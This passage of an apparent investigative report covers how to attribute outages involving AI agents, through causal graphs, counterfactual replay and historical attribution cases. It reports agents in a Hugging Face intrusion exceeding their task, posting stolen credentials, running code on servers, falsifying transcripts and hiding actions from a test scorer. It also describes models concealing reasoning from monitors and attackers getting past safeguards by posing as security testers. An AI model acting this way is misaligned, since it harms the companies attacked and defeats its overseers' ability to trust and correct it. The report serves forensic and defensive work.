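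In a small test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), ten emails to an agent were enough to bring down its owner's mail server. The tester, who did not own the agent, asked it to remember their conversations, then sent the emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. The agent did not warn its owner before the server failed. The tester did this deliberately, but a customer with large files might have done the same by accident. The test involved one agent and one server, so it doesn't show that such failures spread. The closest real case remains the July 2026 failure of OpenAI's package store, which hundreds of agents were using.

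### How an attacker can produce the same pattern

An attacker who knows these tests can plan around them, most simply by imitating a crowd, as Kandula and colleagues described. Hijacked machines can use addresses from networks that already visit the site, and slow down when the site does. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) cites an estimate that 27 percent of distributed denial-of-service attacks come in pulses, which investigators could mistake for a system stuck in a loop. Cloudflare's staff made the reverse mistake in 2025, when they took repeated failures caused by a faulty file for an attack.

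Setting off a real cascade takes less effort than faking one. An attacker who finds a service close to its limit can send a short burst of traffic and stop. If the burst is large enough, retries will keep the service down for hours, and every later failure will follow the dependency map because the cascade is real. The best evidence of the attack would be in network records from the first few minutes, if they still exist. With agents, the trigger could be a false price or a fake notice instead of traffic, so investigators should find out who published whatever the agents reacted to.

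An attacker can also target a shared supplier. If someone had broken into AWS and deleted DynamoDB's addresses on purpose, customers would have seen the same failures in much the same order. An attack on an agent platform would produce failures that match its customer list, and so would a fault in the platform's own agents. The pattern of failures outside the supplier doesn't show which happened, so investigators have to check the supplier's records of who or what made the first change. The supplier may prefer one explanation to the other.

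## Reconstructing what the agents did and whether their combination caused the failure

The order in which services failed can point to a platform's agents, but investigators need the agents' traces to learn what the agents did and why. Investigators first work out what prompted each action, then test whether the outage would have happened without some or all of the agents.

### Linking each action to what prompted it

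Investigators begin by collecting the trace of every agent that used the failed service shortly before the outage, along with anything that shaped those agents' behaviour. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep records of an agent's activity, documents on how they built it, and details of its tools. Some failures have little to do with the model. In one of their examples, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the software around the model doesn't pass on all the error messages.

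The search for hidden instructions works backwards from one harmful action, whereas a full reconstruction links every action to the message, file or delegated task that prompted it. Sardianos and colleagues propose drawing these links as a causal graph. Each point is a principal, agent, message, tool call, stored note or similar item, and each arrow shows one of them influencing another. Each arrow is labelled with the type of influence, so the graph distinguishes an agent that read a note from the agent that wrote it.

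In the calendar quarrel, the graph would contain a loop. The builder's agent moves the meeting, which triggers a notice. The architect's agent reads the notice and moves the meeting back, which triggers another notice to the builder's agent. Other arrows would lead from each notice to the subcontractors' agents, and from them back to the calendar service. An investigator could see from the graph why the meeting kept moving and where most of the requests came from.

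A graph of every possible influence would have too many arrows, because any sentence in a model's context might have affected any later action. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, narrow the choice by working backwards from the final result. They follow handoffs between agents, as well as figures, identifiers and quoted phrases that recur in the trace. They ignore anything that appears in more than about a quarter of the records, because it would link almost everything together. Sardianos and colleagues also use similar wording to find possible links, but they would accept a link as evidence only if removing the earlier text changed the later action.

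Wijk and colleagues followed the Hugging Face intrusion by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. On 10 July an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board. Early the next day it found a way to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped their other projects to upload their own malicious datasets. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own code on the servers.

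This sequence shows how the intrusion developed, but not that it depended on 38148c. Other agents were also looking for credentials, and one might have found some later.

### Joining traces from different platforms

A single platform usually gives each agent, task and message an identifier, but two platforms may have no identifiers in common. Sardianos and colleagues point out that MCP, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in auditing. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, provides only an identifier for matching related messages.

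Without a shared identifier, investigators can look for the same content in both traces, such as a booking number or the exact text of a message. They can also compare when messages were sent and received, after correcting the clocks. A booking number that appears in two firms' traces and nowhere else is strong evidence of a link. A matching time is much weaker evidence during an outage, when thousands of messages may arrive in the same second.

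Names can mislead investigators. Wijk and colleagues kept finding the term "PHASEONE" on the message board and at first thought it was a phase of some project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. The agent that had started the board and its successor both used versions of the name, so anyone who treated them as one agent would have misunderstood who was directing the work.

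The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each agent, and no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the times of individual actions and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Such estimates can show roughly when a project began, but they may not be precise enough to show which of two agents was reacting to the other.

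Comparing records can reveal gaps as well as links. Some gaps in the transcripts arose because resets of an agent's computing environment wiped recent entries, but the messages the agent had already sent stayed on the board. If a message on the board has no matching action in the sender's transcript, investigators can therefore tell that part of the transcript is missing, and roughly where.

### What each level of access allows

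How much investigators can reconstruct depends on what access they have to the platforms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

The model provider has the training data and links the behaviour to poisoned examples there, with high confidence. The firm has the assistant's instructions, logs and reference documents, but not the model. It finds that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the safety checks ran as intended, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator who can observe only what the assistant says and does can show a pattern of harmful behaviour, but cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model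 or in something the assistant read. By then, the provider has also updated the model.

For an outage involving several agents, the three levels allow roughly the following:

| Access | What investigators can do | What they still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the models, settings and traces | Trace actions to their causes, examine the models' training, and run the incident again without certain agents | What agents on other platforms did between receiving a message and acting on it |
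| Logs only | Link actions to messages and files, find loops and hostile instructions, and rerun the parts they control | Whether a hidden flaw in the model contributed |
| Outside behaviour only | Measure the timing and volume of requests, and test a similar agent | What the agents had read, and what their principals had asked for |

In a cross-border outage, investigators will probably have different access to different agents, perhaps full access at one platform, logs from another and nothing from a third. If the third platform's agent received a message and then flooded a service with requests, investigators can see both events. But they can't tell whether the agent was reacting to the message or following an instruction from its principal that arrived at about the same time.

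*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing material matters, using 220 failures from three agent systems. Software tried to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong. With full traces, it named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. With only the agents' outputs, and without their inputs or a description of the system, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. A platform that hands over its agents' outputs but not their inputs therefore leaves out much of what investigators need.

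### How well software finds the responsible agent

A large incident can produce more text than people can read, so investigators will want software to find the important parts. Researchers test such software on failed runs in which experts have marked the agent and step they hold responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used set of these runs, with 184 failures from 127 systems whose agents work together to answer questions. The researchers call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If a run has several, they choose the earliest. The best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent. People also found the task hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their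 labels.

The best results from 2026 are much higher. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise steps that differ from those in successful runs, then had a language model judge the most unusual ones. On Who&When, their method identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the right step in 50.0 percent. Luo and colleagues reached 69.6 and 46.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 5.5. *FALAT* (2026) found that larger models did not reliably locate the right step.

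Accuracy falls as traces get longer. On 1,140 traces averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' best score for identifying the exact step was 23.6 percent, and their method came within five steps of it in 36.2 percent of cases. During an outage, one busy agent could take thousands of steps.

Some higher scores come from artificial failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its program found the exact step in 90.9 percent of the failures in a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made that collection by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. The *RecordRoute* program found the step in only 27.1 percent of naturally occurring failures.

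The program may have learned to detect signs of the insertion. It still found 86.8 percent of the inserted errors when the researchers masked the content words, so it can hardly have relied on what the agents were discussing. On agent software it had not seen in training, it was right 49.0 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for always choosing the last step.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in language models trained on the same collection. On runs from one agent program, these models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points because they had learned to look for where the agent's reasoning stopped. When the researchers added relevant reasoning after that place, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 99 points.

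Software may identify the right agent for the wrong reason. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one simple method identified the right agent in 59.8 percent of cases but the right step in only 6.9 percent. A typical run has five or six agents, and one often does most of the work, so a guess at the agent can easily be correct.

Which mistake counts as decisive also depends on a convention. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent made the decisive mistake, because its error came earlier. Chen and colleagues would blame the second, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that several researchers think it often makes little sense to label a single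 step as decisive.

This is a serious limitation in an outage. The tests cover agents that worked together on one task and gave a wrong answer, whereas the agents in an outage may work for different firms and each do what its principal asked. The calendar quarrel contains no mistaken step, but software that has to identify one will do so anyway, and may well pick whichever agent moved the meeting last.

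Investigators can still use the software to decide what to read first. In 126 natural failures that averaged fewer than nine steps each, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked as most likely included the right one 77.8 percent of the time. But nobody should accuse a company just because a program picked out its agent.

### How far to trust the records

Traces can be false as well as incomplete. For example, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. The best way to check a trace is to compare it with records the agent could not alter, such as the recipient's copy of a message or the logs of a service the agent used.

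An agent's stated reasoning needs even more caution. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but they may act for reasons that the text does not mention. Sardianos and colleagues would keep this text in the causal graph as something for investigators to explain, but would never draw an arrow from it to an action.

That rule may be too strict for cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the agents' reasoning helped show that they were trying to pass a test. Many of them wanted to disguise their actions from the test's automated scorer but cared little about disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. An agent that expects investigators to read its reasoning might write something different.

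Reasoning is also becoming less visible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) describes some of the institute's tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and the institute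 gave no figures for how often models do the same in normal use.

It is getting harder to conclude that an agent had no plan to cause harm just because its trace doesn't contain one. What the agent read and did is better evidence than what it wrote about its motives.

Using AI to read the traces adds another source of error. In the Hugging Face case, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository and given the change an innocent description. The AI system that summarised this for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When they asked a second AI system to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, because the other agents had approved the change. A person therefore needs to read the important passages, even if software selected them.

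### Running the incident again

A causal graph shows what could have influenced what. To find out whether the outage depended on a particular agent, investigators can rerun the recorded incident without that agent, a method called counterfactual replay. If the outage still happens, it did not depend on that agent alone.

In the design by Sardianos and colleagues, the platform keeps what it needs to repeat the run, including each model's version, the settings that control its random choices, and every tool reply. The replay software then repeats the run without the chosen agent. The other agents receive nothing from it and can behave differently. When they use a tool, the software supplies the recorded replies, so the replay does not affect the real world.

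Models can respond differently each time, so investigators have to repeat the replay and count how often the harm recurs. They calculate the effect of removing an agent as:

*v* = (chance of harm with every agent present) − (chance of harm without the chosen agent)

If the outage almost always recurs with every agent present, *v* is roughly the probability that removing the agent prevents it. It helps to check this first, because if the outage doesn't recur with every agent present, the replay probably lacks something important, and removing agents will show little.

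A small number of replays can be misleading. If the outage recurs in all 20 replays run without a certain agent, there could still be up to a 14 percent chance that removing the agent prevents the outage, at 95 percent confidence.

Investigators can also remove a message rather than an agent. If they delete a hostile instruction from a meeting invitation and the agent still cancels every booking, the instruction was not needed to cause the harm. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately where possible. When it cannot isolate the cause, it records the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. Outage investigators would benefit from recording unresolved cases the same way.

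Backup agents complicate the test. If investigators remove an agent that has a backup, the backup may take over and do the same harmful thing, and the first agent will seem not to have mattered. Sardianos and colleagues deal with this by keeping the backup inactive, as it was in the real incident. If the harm then disappears, the first agent was a cause.

Removing one agent while holding the others to their real behaviour doesn't help when several agents flooded a service at the same time, because the remaining agents still reproduce the flood. Investigators have to remove several agents together.

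### Measuring the effect of the combination

Sardianos and colleagues propose a figure called the synergy residual, written *ρ* (rho). It compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the effects of removing them one at a time:

*ρ* = (*v*(*A*) − sum of *v*(*a*)) / *v*(*A*)

Here *A* is the whole group of agents, *v*(*A*) is the probability that removing all of them prevents the harm, and *v*(*a*) is the probability that removing only agent *a* prevents it. The formula applies only when *v*(*A*) is greater than zero.

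If three firms' purchasing agents keep retrying a booking service, and each sends enough requests to overload it, removing one agent rarely helps because the other two still overload the service. In a different failure, one agent might misread a price notice, a second might place a huge order because of the mistake, and a third might pass the order to a warehouse system, which crashes. Removing any one of these three agents would usually prevent the crash.

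| | Three redundant agents | Three agents in series |
|---|---|---|
| *v*(*a*) for each agent | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Sum of the three | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| *v*(*A*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *ρ* | (0.95 − 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.84 | (0.95 − 2.85) / 0.95 = −2 |

In the first case, the value of 0.84 shows that the agents together caused the outage, even though an investigator who tested them one at a time would find that none of them mattered much.

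Sardianos and colleagues would also divide responsibility among the agents using the Shapley value, a standard formula from game theory. Because the three agents are alike in each case, each would receive a third of 0.95, or about 0.32, whether they were redundant or in series. The shares alone would not distinguish the two cases, so it helps to report *ρ* as well.

A high *ρ* shows that the combination of agents caused the harm, but someone may still have planned it. An adversary could tell a thousand agents to each send a modest number of requests, so that removing any one agent would make no difference. *ρ* would then be close to 1, just as it would if a thousand customers' agents all responded to the same sale. Sardianos and colleagues call the adversary's method attribution laundering, and they designed the residual partly to expose it. To tell the two cases apart, investigators have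 to find out who instructed the agents and why.

A low *ρ* doesn't rule out emergent agent failure either. Removing either the builder's agent or the architect's agent would have prevented the quarrel, so *v*(*a*) is about 1 for each, *v*(*A*) is also about 1, and *ρ* is about −1. Yet the harm came entirely from the two agents' interaction. The residual distinguishes agents that could replace one another from agents that were each necessary, and an emergent failure can involve either kind.

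Investigators should always report *v*(*A*) alongside *ρ*. If removing all the agents prevents the outage only 10 percent of the time and removing any single agent has no effect, *ρ* equals 1. But the outage would probably have happened without any agents, which suggests an ordinary fault.

The whole method is untried. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as an architecture, not a working system. Nobody has calibrated the residual on incidents with known causes or studied how it behaves for groups that contain both redundant agents and agents in series.

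### What stands in the way of a replay

Randomness is the easiest obstacle to handle, since investigators can repeat the replay and report the range of results. They may have no remedy if the provider has since updated or retired a model. If a provider has changed a model without saying so, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim from a replay.

This can happen soon after an incident. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the agents, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not question the model or rerun the intrusion.

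Outside systems also change after the incident. A website may have new prices, and a supplier may have fixed the fault that agents were reacting to. Recorded replies solve only part of this problem, because an agent that behaves differently in the replay may send a request that has no recorded reply.

The recorded replies from an outage include the failing service's error messages. If investigators remove half the agents but the replay software still returns those errors, the remaining agents will keep retrying, and the missing agents will appear to have made no difference. Investigators therefore need a simulated service that recovers when the load drops, and their result can be no more reliable than that simulation.

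Agents may behave differently in a replay than they did in the incident, even if everything else is the same. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI report, models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A model that recognised the replay as a test could be more careful than it was in the real incident.

Fully replaying any large case may take too much computation. Calculating *ρ* for the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, using 100 replays for each agent left out, would take about 70,000 replays of 699 agents each, or about 49 million agent runs. Small errors would also add up. If each *v*(*a*) were too high by 0.001, the sum for 700 agents would be too high by 0.7.

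Investigators can reduce the work by removing agents in groups, such as all the agents from one platform, but the choice of groups changes *ρ*. If the three redundant purchasing agents ran on one platform and investigators treated them as a single unit, *ρ* would be zero instead of 0.84. Investigators who report a value for *ρ* should therefore state what they counted as one agent.

When replay is impossible, Sardianos and colleagues would limit the finding to describing what the records contain. That seems too strict for simple cases. If both traces from the calendar case are complete, and the moves stopped as soon as the platform paused one agent, few people would doubt what caused them. The rule makes more sense for hundreds of agents on several platforms, where someone can easily write a plausible account that is hard to check.

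## Looking for a person or state behind the agents

A replay may show that a group of agents caused an outage, but not whether anyone intended it. To find out, investigators trace each agent's task back to whoever set it. They also check whether an outsider steered the agents and whether anyone involved had a reason to want the service down. Security specialists call this search attribution.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes attribution as work on three levels. Technical staff establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine this with other information, such as political tensions or the habits of known groups, to work out what sort of operation it was. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. In Rid and Buchanan's view, the quality of the answer depends on the investigators' resources and time, and on the adversary's skill.

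They wrote for cases with an attacker to find. When agents have done the damage, officials have to consider the possibility that no person or state was behind it, or they may settle on the most plausible suspect.

### Following a task back to its principal

Investigators start with an agent that did damage and ask which account started it and what task it received. If another agent gave it the task, they ask the same about that agent. In the calendar quarrel, tracing the builder's agent back to the builder takes one step. In the Hugging Face case, the chain often ran through other agents before it reached OpenAI's hacking test.

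The user's original request is usually better evidence of intent than anything later in the trace. "Keep my site meetings in the morning" and "keep the calendar service busy until it fails" could produce similar traffic. The platform should have the wording of the request, and the user's computer may have it too. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes how the sessions agent programs save can show what the user asked for, which systems they discussed and what the agent had already done. Police who seize a suspect's computer can read these sessions.

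Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's security researchers studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes one set, in which a person with little understanding of programming used a model to build tools for denial-of-service attacks. The person first claimed to be testing the protection on a home network.

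Hackers often succeeded because each request looked innocent on its own. Investigators therefore need to see the whole history of requests and check any purpose the user gave. If the user claimed to be testing a home network, the traffic records will show whose network the tool hit.

### Accounts, payments and rented computers

An account name proves little, since the owner may have given false details or someone may have stolen the password. Investigators learn more from what accounts have in common. Suppose a thousand purchasing agents flood a booking service. If they belong to a thousand customers who signed up over two years and paid with their own cards, a single sponsor is unlikely. If 900 of the accounts date from the same week and one company paid for them all, investigators should ask that company why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a travel agency buying agents for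 its staff.

Network addresses need similar care. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI warns that the addresses it lists for recent AI-assisted attacks belong to cloud companies, which reassign them to other customers. To connect an address with a person, investigators need to know who was renting it at the exact time of the attack.

Sometimes there is no platform to ask, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model themselves. The only trace may then be on a computer the attacker controls.

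The chain may also lead to text from an outsider, as in prompt injection. The principal whose agent obeyed the text is then a victim, and investigators repeat the same checks on whoever published the text.

### Motive and preparation

Almost any large outage benefits somebody, such as a competitor, a hostile government or an investor shorting the victim's shares. A motive is therefore weak evidence unless the outage also fits how a particular suspect usually behaves. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) relays Microsoft's description of Storm-0940, a group that has been stealing data from many industries since 2021. Finding such a group inside a failed network would not by itself explain the failure, because data thieves usually want to go unnoticed. They could still have caused it by mistake, as the Triton intruders did.

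Investigators may also learn little at first from the choice of victims. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server left open online, from which somebody had used AI agents to help scan millions of targets and break into more than 900. The break-ins were opportunistic. The signs of human interest came afterwards, when the operator sorted through the access, checked the stolen data and concentrated on some victims.

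Signs of preparation are more useful, because an emergent agent failure doesn't require any. Investigators look for accounts opened in bulk, a trial run against a smaller service, or an instruction to start at a set time. But agents can also prepare. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes in May and probing its network in June, weeks before they entered Hugging Face. Investigators therefore have to establish whether people or agents made the preparations.

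Timing alone can mislead. On 13 November 2026, the day of the nationwide ground stop in the United States, the FBI published a warning about ARTEX, a program that runs hacking agents. Many people connected ARTEX to the ground stop, but the warning described intrusions going back to August, and Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking ARTEX to any of that month's outages. Only the records of each outage could establish a connection, as *ARTEX and the November Outages* (Distributed Thinking Systems, 2026) points out.

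Real attacks happened at the same time. Stanton reports that on 16 November hackers used a flaw in the service Optimizely to put malicious code on websites associated with at least 178 organisations. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the Agriculture Department, one of the agencies with disrupted systems, reported a security incident.

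### What an ordered campaign looks like

In September 2025 Anthropic detected people using its Claude models to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

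The operators began each intrusion by entering a target. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software then divided the work into small jobs for groups of agents, and each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

People still made the important decisions. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. In another, agents spent two to six hours extracting a database and sorting its contents by their value to an intelligence service. A person then took five to twenty minutes to approve what to steal. The operators also seem to have passed their access to other teams.

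These details are good evidence that people ordered the intrusions. Anthropic also says they worked for a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not publish the evidence for that, so outsiders can't assess the claim. Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude, and the operators may have been doing other work elsewhere.

ARTEX lets many more people work this way. According to the FBI's November advisory, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a user describes a goal in ordinary language and ARTEX's agents turn it into commands with little further human involvement. Some intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access.

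ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to other companies' models. On the attackers' systems that analysts examined, DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common, partly because they had no visible safety limits when the user presented the work as a security test.

In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed one of these campaigns to Storm-0940. The hackers had taken over the identity of a backup application made by ConnectWise, a software company, and used it to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft accounts. IntelFusions gives the rate as 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft already knew the group's usual methods, such as trying common passwords on many accounts and adding credentials to existing cloud applications, but the speed was new.

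The use of ARTEX does not by itself identify who used it. Microsoft has linked the tool to a separate criminal group that targets financial companies, and the security company CrowdStrike has linked it to hackers it calls Vapor Panda. By late November researchers had counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online, some of which belonged to legitimate testers. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the tool's developer, whom the press has identified as a Chinese engineer, denies responsibility for crimes committed with it.

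The FBI named no culprits in a broader warning on 5 December. But American officials think hackers affiliated with China most likely carried out recent hacks of the CIA and the FBI using AI, according to PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026).

### Comparing the espionage campaign with the Hugging Face intrusion

In both the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion, groups of agents used stolen credentials against real companies. The records of the two incidents differ mainly in what people asked for and decided.

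| Record | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Break into an organisation that the operator named | Use a given flaw in a given program, as a test | Strongly |
| Choice of target | People chose it | Agents chose it while looking for the test's scorer | Strongly |
| Approval of important steps | People approved exploits, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft | Agents approved or vetoed one another's plans; investigators found no human approval | Strongly, if the record is complete |
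| Range of targets | About 30 organisations of interest to a spy | Mainly one company that might hold information about the test | Moderately |
| Treatment of stolen material | Agents sorted it by intelligence value | Agents opened five datasets related to hacking tests, but also copied source code and passwords | Moderately |
| Preparation | People built the software that directed the agents at targets | Agents had already built their own message board | Moderately, once it is clear who prepared |
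| Tools | Mostly common security tools | Tools that agents wrote or found as they went | Weakly |
| Speed | Several operations a second at the peak | About 17,600 actions in under five days | Weakly |

The platform, not the victim, has the records that best distinguish the cases. Hugging Face found decoy activity among the intruder's actions, which a security team would ordinarily take as a sign that a person was trying to mislead it.

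Even the original task can be misleading, because both sets of records mention a security test. OpenAI was running one, but the operators in the espionage campaign had invented theirs. To tell the difference, investigators can look outside the trace for a contract, a test plan or staff who supervised the work. They should also ask the target whether it had agreed to a test.

Human approvals are likely to become rarer. An ARTEX user may type one sentence and leave, so that sentence could be the only evidence of intent. If it is missing from the trace, what remains may look much like the trace of agents that chose the target themselves.

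Most of what OpenAI's agents did can be explained by the impossible tasks, without assuming that anyone ordered an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also found evidence that its training might have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour.

Both cases involved stealing information, and neither was meant to bring down a service. An attacker who only wanted an outage would have no reason to sort stolen files, so several of the differences in the table might not appear.

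### The Illinois water pump, 2011

In November 2011 a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. Staff checked the logs of the computer that controlled it and found that someone had logged in from a Russian IP address five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported that a hacker had got into the system and damaged the pump, and news outlets soon described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

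*Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report* (Zetter, 2011) reports that the login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system. The utility had called him in June for advice, and he had connected to look at some data while on holiday in Russia with his family. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody called him before the centre issued its report. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion.

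Somebody really had logged in from Russia. The mistake was to infer who it was from the location, and then to connect the login with a failure five months later. This mistake would be even easier to make with agents, because they often run in data centres far from their principals. An American shop's purchasing agent might connect from Singapore only because the platform had spare computers there. Investigators should contact the account's owner before they draw any conclusion from the address.

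### The false clues in Olympic Destroyer, 2018

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the Wi-Fi and took down the official website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer. Parts of it resembled code from Chinese and North Korean hackers, and security companies began to point to different culprits.

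The most promising clue in the Olympic Destroyer malware was forged. It was a Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's programming tools record which of their versions built a file. The header in one of the malware's files exactly matched one from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. The security company Kaspersky explains in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that the header listed a much older set of tools than the code required. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus program, presumably so that investigators would find it.

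Other evidence led to Russia. *The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, started with a malicious document sent to people connected with the Games. He traced the servers behind it and similar documents to a web address that Russian hackers had used against American state election boards in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia also had an obvious motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the national flag for doping.

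Copying the header took little work. The attackers would have needed to plan the deception years earlier or take over another group's equipment to fake the servers as well. Investigators should give more weight to clues that are hard to forge and clues the culprit probably did not expect them to find.

Most clues about agents are easy to forge. The FBI suggests searching logs for the word "artex" in account names and in the names used to identify programs, but anyone can type that word. An attacker can also write prompts in another country's language or choose a model from that country. A more ambitious attacker could set up a conflict between a few hundred ordinary agents over a service and attack it at the same moment, hoping that investigators would blame the conflict. The replay described earlier could expose this by showing that the agents alone would not have brought the service down.

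### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, with the Dow Jones index at one point down nearly 1,000 points. The market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published an explanation that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

According to the regulators, it began at 2:32 in the afternoon, when an investment company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the American share market. The company used a program set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the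 investment company's program sold faster.

Prices stabilised after the exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The regulators' account describes something close to an emergent failure, in which programs belonging to different firms each followed their own instructions and the crash came from how they reacted to one another.

In April 2015 the United States charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors alleged that he had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Other traders would see the orders, expect prices to fall and sell, and Sarao could profit from the movement. On the day of the crash, his false orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell orders waiting in that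 market. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Because he did not stand trial, no jury decided how much he had contributed to the crash.

The government argued that his orders helped create an imbalance between buyers and sellers, one of the conditions for the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the complete record of orders, including cancelled ones, and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. In their simulation, a large, badly handled sale could crash a fragile market without any spoofing.

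The timing partly supports them, because Sarao's program stopped at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. But it had been running for more than two hours by then and could already have made the market more fragile. The simulation shows that a crash could happen without him, but not whether this one would have happened, or been as deep, if he had stayed out of the market that day.

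On the evidence, the interaction between programs explains most of the fall. Sarao was also guilty of a crime, though his part in the fall may have been small. He was charged with manipulating prices for profit, not with trying to crash the market, so in this report's terms he did not order an attack. He is closer to the adversary who publishes a false notice for purchasing agents to read, except that he wanted a much smaller effect than the crash that followed.

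The regulators' report did not mention him or spoofing. The regulators had found an explanation that seemed sufficient, and years later investigators used the exchange's records of who had placed each order to identify him. An investigator who finds that agents' interactions were enough to cause an outage should still look for somebody who gave the agents false information, and should then test separately how much difference that information made.

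## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

By this stage investigators may have some findings that suggest an attack and others that suggest the agents caused the outage by interacting. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them. Investigators start with how probable each explanation seemed beforehand, then raise or lower that probability according to how likely their findings would be if the explanation were true. For an outage involving AI agents they will have to guess many of these numbers, but the calculation still helps them see which findings matter most and how much the conclusion depends on the guesses.

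### A worked example

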